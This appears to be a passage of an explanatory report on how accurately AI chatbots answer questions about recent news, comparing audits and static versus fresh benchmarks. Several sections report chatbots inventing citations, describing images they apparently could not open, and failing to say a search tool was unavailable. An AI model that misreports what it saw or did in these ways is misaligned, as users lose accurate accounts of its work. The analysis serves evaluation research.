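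Search can cause individual errors. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Talbot and Olson found that six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both published it, and News.com.au had NewsGuard's highest possible reliability score, 100, so preferring reputable websites would not have prevented the error. NewsGuard's staff established that the story was false by reading the flight histories and asking the tracking company, which a chatbot can't do with a web search alone.

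A tester could measure the effect of search by putting the same claims to the same chatbots on the same day with search on and off. Repeating both tests with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is weak would separate the effect of search from the effect of how readily the chatbots answer.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It licenses its data to AI companies and has cited the 35% figure to promote its own AI news service. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is another reason to look at the whole series.

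### What the prompt types add to the rate

A chatbot's overall rate of false answers also depends on the mix of prompts. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes a 2026 audit in which NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. In English, Le Chat gave false answers to about 10% of neutral prompts, 60% of leading ones and 80% of malicious ones. The three types were weighted equally, so the overall rate was 50%. If nine in ten prompts were neutral and the rest were leading, the rate would be about 15%.

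NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that some people have an agenda. This is a fair reason to test those prompts but a poor reason to average the results with those from other prompts. Someone who asks for a fake news post already knows what they want, so a chatbot that complies has failed to prevent misuse, while a chatbot that gives a false answer to a neutral question has misinformed the user.

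Including malign prompts in the average can also make a chatbot look better. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Iranian false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 7 of 40 answers to innocent and leading prompts (17.5%) and in 2 of 20 answers to malign ones (10%). Leaving out the malign prompts would lower Le Chat's rate of repeating false claims to 35% but raise Claude's from 15% to 17.5%.

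The Claude audit also shows why auditors read the sources a chatbot cites. One false story was that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in the Tisza river while fleeing conscription. Claude confirmed it and linked to two pages. One belonged to the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites made to look like local news. The other was a 2024 article from the Russian state outlet RT, which reported 45 deaths, a correct figure at the time. The RT article contradicted Claude's answer, and it also contained an unrelated false claim about Ukrainian losses.

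Marchl and colleagues describe a "sharp increase" in Claude's use of Russian state-affiliated sources, from 4% of answers to typical users in earlier audits to 15% in this one. The 15% is three answers out of 20, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The EBU and BBC study used 30 core questions based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and avoided trick questions. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the 22 broadcasters put the core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

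The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. The 45% is easy to misread as the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, and includes answers that had no sources or linked to pages that didn't support them. EBU's published counts give these rates for each assistant:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations |
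|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. With misquotations included, the four were about level, at 18–22%.

These rates may not match everyday use because the study differed from it in two ways. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which users rarely make. This may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse, since it sometimes named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. But the broadcasters also lifted their blocks on AI companies' software during the test, so the assistants had better access to their articles than usual.

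The questions also varied in difficulty. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A study with more questions about developing stories would have produced a higher overall rate.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 core and additional questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The report links this to NewsGuard's finding and suggests that inaccuracy rises when assistants try to answer everything, but its own figures don't support that. In the BBC's part of the two studies, refusals fell from 13 to 1, while the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Gemini, which had made 12 of the 13 earlier refusals, made none in the second round, and its rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

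That comparison also has weaknesses, because the BBC used paid versions of three assistants the first time and the second set of questions had fewer stories that were still developing. The fall in accuracy problems across all four assistants, from 31% to 25%, is also small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, an assistant can clearly refuse less without making more errors.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It seems not to have run another round, so these results are for products that are now a year and a half old.

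### Finding the article behind a quotation

The Tow Center tested only sourcing. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools. They asked the tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

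Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more incorrect ones, because they declined less often.

Any wrong detail made an answer at least "partially incorrect", so the 60% includes some answers that named the right article but gave a bad link. Few people use a chatbot this way, and the researchers ran each query only once. But the task was easy for a search engine, and a tool that couldn't find the article could have replied that it hadn't found it.

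The refusals had different causes. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the publishers blocked its software. Gemini declined some excerpts because they seemed political, saying it wasn't answering questions about elections and political figures. Those refusals reflected company policy rather than an admission of ignorance. The non-responses in NewsGuard's early rounds also varied, with some chatbots citing their cutoff dates and others avoiding sensitive topics. Part of the fall in non-responses from 31% to 0% may therefore come from companies dropping such policies, rather than from chatbots becoming less likely to admit when they don't know.

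### Deciding whether to search

An assistant with web search doesn't use it for every question, because searching costs the company money and makes the user wait. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) explains that an automatic *router* chooses the assistant's tools based on the wording and context of the question. If the router wrongly treats what the model learned in training as sufficient, the model answers without searching, however good the search engine is.

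A router may not search the web for "Who is the Pope?" because nothing in the wording suggests that the answer has changed. Chatbots can get strange but true stories wrong for another reason. After Perplexity denied that Maduro had been captured, a company spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power.

Answers sometimes contain clues about whether the chatbot searched. In the EBU study, Gemini was asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two of them had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini called the idea a misconception, suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film and gave no sources, so it seems to have skipped the search. Copilot, however, misused evidence it had when answering a question about the Pope. It cited a Wikipedia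 page and gave the date of Francis's death, but still named him as the current pope.

Links are only a rough guide to whether an assistant searched. It can search without citing anything, and it can invent a link. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of the citations from Grok 3's 200 answers led to error pages. A tester using an API can often get a log of each search and the pages it returned, which is much better evidence. In a consumer app, the tester has to note any on-screen sign of a search, along with the time, model, account type and location. Each question needs a new chat, so that earlier messages don't affect the router, and several attempts on different days.

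The next step is to ask every question again with search forced on. Suppose a tester does this with 100 questions about the week's news:

| What the assistant did in normal use | Questions | Wrong in normal use | Wrong with search forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| Didn't search | 15 | 12 | 2 |

The assistant's accuracy in normal use is 79%. Ten of its 21 errors go away when it has to search, so a better router could nearly halve the error rate without any change to the model or the search engine. The other 11 need a different fix. The test should also include some questions about settled facts, because an assistant that searched for everything would score well on news but be slow and expensive to run.

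### Two audits from August 2026

Two audits published in August 2026 seem to disagree about how well chatbots handle false stories. In February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about the claims it was checking, just before it published each article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months and concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check facts, especially during breaking news.

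NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported better results. NPR, the US public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

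| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 stories spread by foreign states | Whatever the charity was checking, mostly images and videos |
| Timing | Mid-July, for stories dating back as far as December | Just before a fact-check appeared, and again afterwards |
| Questions | Neutral and leading | Neutral |
| Products | Public chatbots with web access | Models reached through APIs |
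| What counted as a failure | Not clearly rejecting the central claim | A major error, even on a side issue |
| Result | About 75% debunked | 39 errors out of an unstated total |

The most important limitation is that the total number of claims Full Fact asked about is missing. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, and one entry can cover several models. Counting only the 33 earlier entries, at least one model went wrong on about 16% of claims if the charity asked about 200, or 66% if it asked about 50. Because the rate is so uncertain, the two audits may not disagree.

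Full Fact asked only neutrally worded questions, which are usually the easiest, so the wording can't explain the errors it found. The subject matter probably explains many of them. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 are about whether an image or video was real or what it showed. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. The objection has some merit, because when asked about a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, one model described it as the back of a bus and another as a car boot sale, which suggests that neither had seen it. But a model should report when it can't open a picture, and these answers look made up.

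Full Fact's test was also harder because a search is less likely to find a correction before a fact-checker has published one. After publication, Grok and one Gemini model debunked several of the claims by citing Full Fact's own articles. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Repeating the test before publication would have shown how often that happens. Grok also corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but introduced another by saying he wasn't the mayor. NPR cites a working paper with a similar finding, that AI tools were wrong more often when there were few reliable sources and many dubious ones.

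Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Two of the three Gemini models were old, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in seven of the 33 entries. Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so its result doesn't show what a user would have read on the day.

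NPR also compared the chatbots with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. Yandex may have worsened the search engines' average on Russian stories, though, and 15 stories are too few for a precise comparison.

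The short AI summaries shown above search results did worse than either. Overall, they still debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's failed to do so more than half the time. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so the products weren't all answering the same questions.

NPR's grading was strict about where in an answer a correction appeared. Meta AI was asked about a supposed report in the French magazine Le Point that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Claude had repeated the same invented story in April. Meta AI presented the report as real, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before reaching it. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave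 useful context and that the questions were rare.

The chatbots' failure rate was about a quarter, slightly below the 28% in NewsGuard's January round. NPR left out the malign prompts, on which some chatbots do worst, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

A later test with NPR's exact questions would be even less informative, because Google has already updated some of the answers and the failed Bing searches that NPR passed on to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. Auditors who want to know whether the products have improved need to keep some questions private until they reuse them.

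## Checking whether static tests overstate reliability

Developers publish static benchmark scores with almost every new model. These scores can make a model look more or less reliable than it is, depending on what the reader wants to learn from them:

| What the reader wants to know | Why the score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | Training covers the older events in the test better than recent ones | Some gold answers are out of date |
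| How well it searches | The model already knows or suspects many of the answers | The test's search software may be worse than the product's |
| How well a deployed assistant serves users | Users ask about newer events and make mistakes in their questions | A closed-book test leaves out search, and the questions may be harder than users' own |

The evidence is fairly clear for models without internet access, which correctly answered 55–74% of FreshQA's questions but at most 21.5% of LiveNewsBench's newer ones. FreshQA was a fair measure of what the models knew about its own questions, and its scores overstate their knowledge only when used to estimate what they know about recent news. How well models use search is harder to judge, because a model that answers correctly after searching may have already known the answer.

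### Search questions that models can answer from memory

BrowseComp is a static test of how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 1,266 questions, according to LLM Reference. Each question gives several clues and has a short answer that is easy to check. One question asks for the name of a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

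*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined whether agents find such answers by searching or mostly confirm what they already suspect. Six models first attempted BrowseComp questions without tools, with four tries per question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 20.4%.

A user normally gets one answer, not the best of four. MiniMax's average accuracy per answer was between about 11%, if it was right only once on each question it solved, and 44.5%, if it was right every time. The instructions also told the models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, which a deployed assistant might not do.

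Search tools raised MiniMax's best-of-four score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek's by 49.4. MiniMax therefore found at least 51% of the answers it had failed to give from memory (28.5 out of 55.5), and DeepSeek found at least 62% (49.4 out of 79.6). Memory clearly helps on BrowseComp, but both models also found many answers by searching.

The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection. It has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026). The LiveBrowseComp team removed every document that supported a correct answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. These are the percentages of questions that models got right at least once in four tries:

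| Model | No search | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The researchers argue that a good search agent should keep a plausible answer when a search turns up no support for it. Instead, the unhelpful results seem to have led the models to drop answers they could have given from memory.

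The drop may also be due to different instructions. The closed-book prompt encouraged guessing, while the standard prompt for search agents told most of the models to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". A model that thought of the right name but declined to give it because it couldn't confirm it would have been following that prompt. The published scores don't separate such abstentions from wrong answers, although users would much prefer an abstention. Repeating the search test with the instruction to guess would show how much of the 20-point drop came from caution.

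The researchers also traced the agents' search queries and found that more than half were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. That isn't necessarily a fault, since people also solve puzzles by thinking of a candidate and checking it. More worryingly, when a search did return a supporting document, the four models analysed used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

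In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, by contrast, chatbots almost always extracted the right answer once they had the right article. The results probably differ because one article can answer a typical news question, while a document in BrowseComp-Plus may confirm only one of several clues.

### New questions about obscure facts

The team then wrote 335 new questions to take away the help of memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They took events from six databases, which cover world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and applied three filters:

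1. **Recency.** They dropped an event if someone could have worked out its main facts from information more than 90 days old.
2. **Obscurity.** They removed famous events. For news, a language model rated each story's geographic reach, the fame of the people in it and its effect on society, and about 459,000 articles became about 1,000. The film filter favoured titles with few votes and no box-office revenue, and the earthquake filter looked for ones that people felt but that were not catastrophic.
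3. **Stability.** They removed answers that might change within the 90 days, such as box-office totals and league standings.

People experienced in solving BrowseComp questions turned the remaining events into puzzles. One puzzle gives a film's themes and the names of its two production companies, and the solver has to find the title. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

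Reviewers checked the evidence for each answer and looked for other valid answers among 32 attempts by AI models. They also dropped any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes, and any question answerable from older web pages.

Without search, every model scored below 2%, so the new questions removed nearly all the direct help from memory. This may no longer hold for the current OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose stated cutoffs fall after the film's release. The facts are obscure, which should limit how much these models have learned about them, but anyone using the questions now should first repeat the test without search.

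### How far the scores fell

The team gave 11 models the same search tools and averaged their accuracy over four tries:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
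| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The average drop was large, at 28.6 points. The paper's summary wrongly gives the range as 25–40 points. The two DeepSeek models fell by 23.1 and 13.8 points, and no model fell by more than 35.8.

The summary also states that earlier rankings "no longer reliably predict performance", which is too strong. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The scores in the table give 0.77. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.92.

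The same three models lead both lists. With 335 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so many of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance. BrowseComp showed reasonably well which models search better, but it was poor at predicting how often they would succeed on new facts.

The researchers say scores dropped because memory no longer helped the models. If remembered answers were the main reason, MiniMax's score should have fallen much further than the others, because it correctly answered about twice as many questions without search. It fell by 32.4 points, while the scores of the other five models in the closed-book comparison fell by 29.7 on average. Memory may still have helped in ways that a closed-book test doesn't measure. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about a country's universities can search for good candidates even if it can't name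 the right one without search.

The software may also have widened the gap. Models could use at most 256,000 tokens per question and, unlike many commercial search agents, couldn't summarise earlier steps to save space. The new questions took more steps, so models probably hit the limit more often on them. A product that summarises earlier steps might show a smaller drop.

A model's score depends on the software used to run the test as well as on the questions. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% in Google's set-up, compared with 67.0% here. Comparing Google's figure with the 40.0% on the new questions would show a drop of 45.9 points, of which 18.9 would come from the change in set-up and 27.0 from the change in questions.

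### Whether obscure puzzles resemble users' questions

The best evidence that the new questions are not simply harder is that people solved them about as often as the BrowseComp questions. *LiveBrowseComp* recruited a separate group to try both sets using only web search, and told them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

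The paper doesn't give the number of questions tried. If it was 100 from each set, the difference in solve rates would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Even then, harder questions would be unlikely to explain the whole 28.6-point drop, if questions that are hard for people are also hard for software.

However, matching the difficulty of two sets of puzzles doesn't make either one similar to what users ask. Most people want to know about prominent events, which the researchers deliberately excluded because, they argue, later rounds of training can add famous events to a model "within days". This is doubtful as a general rule, since measurements showed that models' knowledge often faded before the stated cutoff. Excluding prominent events makes the benchmark a cleaner test of search but less representative of everyday questions.

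Memory should matter less for news that is easy to find. In Braintrust's test, models whose scores were far apart without search had similar scores when they used the same search service. The best systems in Suzgun and colleagues' test correctly answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, far above any score in the table.

The 29-point drop applies to puzzles that most people can't solve after two hours of searching, so subtracting it from an assistant's score to estimate how it handles the news would be a mistake. An assistant can still fail on simple questions for reasons that neither set tests, such as a false premise in the question or a decision not to search.

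### When the gold answer is out of date

A static test can also mark an up-to-date answer wrong. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model loses credit for answering India. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in five popular benchmarks.

They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, meaning ones with a factual answer that can change. In July 2025 their software searched the web for the current answers, and an LLM judge compared these with the gold answers. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. A peer reviewer for Jiang and colleagues' paper multiplied them to get the last one:

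| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those with an outdated gold answer | Outdated share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The researchers replied that the last column understates the problem, because the errors are concentrated in the time-sensitive questions. Which column matters depends on how the questions are used. The errors barely change a model's overall TriviaQA score, but anyone who used only the time-sensitive questions to test current knowledge would get badly misleading results.

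The 63.8% for BoolQ can't be right. On its time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini matched the current answer 77.8% of the time and the gold answer 73.3% of the time. So it matched both on at least 51% of these questions, where the two answers must agree. At most 49% of these gold answers can be outdated, or about 6.7% of the whole benchmark. The search or the judge must have made many mistakes on BoolQ, and the other figures may contain some too. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, they judged about 90% of them accurate.

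Jiang and colleagues also tested eight models, most of them small. The *evaluation misleading rate*, the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model gives the current answer but the benchmark marks it wrong, ranged from about 8% to 24%. The *temporal alignment gap* is a model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the benchmark's gold answers. It was positive in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, meaning that the benchmark understated how up to date the model was.

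Two models on TruthfulQA show what this does to a comparison:

| Time-sensitive questions in TruthfulQA | Against gold answers | Against current answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6% | 51.3% | +15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9% | 24.4% | −2.5 |

GPT-4o mini leads by 8.8 points when scored against the old gold answers and by 26.9 points when scored against current ones. An outdated benchmark penalises a model for newer knowledge and can reward another for stale answers. Only about a fifth of TruthfulQA is time-sensitive, so GPT-4o mini's gap of 15.6 points would change its score on the whole benchmark by about 3 points.

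A search-enabled assistant could lose more points to outdated gold answers, because it should find current answers more often. If 7.2% of TruthfulQA's gold answers are outdated, an assistant that always gave the current answer would score about 93%.

Updating the answers is cheap. Jiang and colleagues, in their reply to the reviewer, say that finding current answers to 798 questions from Natural Questions cost $49.53. A person should still check each proposed change, since roughly one in ten retrieved answers may be wrong. At the reported rate, there would be about 190 changes to check.

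Leaving out search causes a much larger understatement. SimpleQA, a static test from OpenAI, is mainly useful as a test of memory. GPT-5 answered about half of its questions correctly in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, but ChatGPT could probably find many of the other answers by searching the web. On Braintrust's news questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 54 points lower without search than with it.

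### What developers report about factual errors

Developers could help by testing the same questions with browsing on and off, as they have sometimes done. *GPT‑5.2: Reliability as a Product* (2025), an essay that relays press coverage of OpenAI's documentation, gives a hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and reports that the rate was lower with web browsing.

Aigazine reports that 5.8% of the same model's responses contained a major error. This is probably the result with browsing on. If so, browsing roughly halved the rate. The same reading suggests that without browsing, GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5 (12.7% against 16.8%), but with browsing it made more (8.8% against 7.3%). A test without browsing would then have favoured the wrong model for people who use ChatGPT with search.

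For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The card reports "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol made, but its discussion doesn't separate results with and without browsing.

These conversations are closer to real use than SimpleQA is, but OpenAI warns that they are unusually error-prone and don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI's selection may also favour the new model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but on different questions. A test containing only the questions the first model got wrong would make the second look far better. The comparison is fair only if the flagged errors came from models other than the two being compared.

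OpenAI also gave its models tasks that needed a search when the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often their final reply failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The test is directly relevant to recent events because a model that can't search should report that instead of answering from old knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists both tests again.

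A ratio such as "ten times" is hard to use without the underlying rates. So is the 52.5% fall in false claims that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 Instant in May (reported in Signal and Syntax, 2026), which could mean a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, summarises results on closed-book factual questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score after subtracting incorrect answers was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

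The card also includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a static test that Anthropic ran with search. The list presumably stops the model from finding published answers online. Without a blocklist, a static test can overstate search ability even when the model has memorized none of the answers, because it may be able to look them up.

Steel.dev lists a BrowseComp score of 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from Google's evaluation of the model. The score measures success on hard searches, not how often the model states something false.

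None of these results is specific to post-cutoff events. Some of the conversations ChatGPT users flagged may well be about recent news, but OpenAI doesn't report those separately. A developer could easily add this breakdown by labelling each question with the date of its event.

### How to compare old and new questions fairly

A difference between a static score and a fresh one means little if the two tests also differed in other ways. A fairer comparison would work like this:

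1. Use the same model version, instructions, search engine and limits for both sets, and mix the questions together so that both run on the same days. Block pages that publish the static test's answers.
2. Ask both sets in the same form, either with answer options or without.
3. Match the questions by subject, by how widely the press covered the event, and by how many facts each answer requires. Events that recur every year are useful here. A question about who lost the 2023 final of a tournament is a natural match for one about the 2026 final.
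4. Check every gold answer again on the day of the test.
5. Run each set with and without search.
6. Have the same judge grade both sets without seeing which one a question came from, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

For example, suppose a developer reports that its assistant scores 88% on a static benchmark, while an outside group reports 62% on last month's news. A tester reruns the comparison and removes one difference at a time:

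| Comparison | Old questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Same version and search settings | 80% | 62% | 18 |
| No answer options in either set | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Outdated gold answers corrected | 76% | 62% | 14 |
| Subjects and difficulty matched | 76% | 68% | 8 |

Most of the published gap came from factors other than the age of the events. One correction widened the gap, so a tester should make every correction rather than stop when the result looks right. If each set has 400 questions, the gap that remains after all the corrections has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true difference is probably between 2 and 14 points.

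The tester then looks at the wrong answers and abstentions in the matched sets:

| With search on | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 68% |
| Wrong | 14% | 12% |
| Abstained | 10% | 20% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 62 | 56 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 34 | 32 |

The static test overstated the assistant's accuracy on new events by 8 points. The assistant abstains more on these events but doesn't give more wrong answers, so the test overstated its reliability by much less for a user who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good. For that user, the assistant is almost as useful on new events as on old ones.

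The closed-book run can help explain the 8 points. Suppose the assistant can answer 160 of the 400 old questions from memory, but only 12 of the 400 new ones. With search on, it gets these results:

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Already knew the answer | 150 of 160 right (94%) | 12 of 12 right |
| Didn't know the answer | 154 of 240 right (64%) | 260 of 388 right (67%) |

When the assistant had to find the answer, it did about as well on new events as on old ones. It scored higher overall on the old set because it already knew more of the answers. The comparison on questions where it had to find the answer isn't quite fair to the old set, since the old facts that a model doesn't know are likely to be obscure and harder to find.

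An older model can provide a second check, as with a rolling benchmark, if its training ended before the events in both sets. If it also scores 8 points lower on the new questions with the same search tools, those questions are probably harder to answer by searching. If it scores about the same on both sets, the newer model's gap more likely comes from memory.
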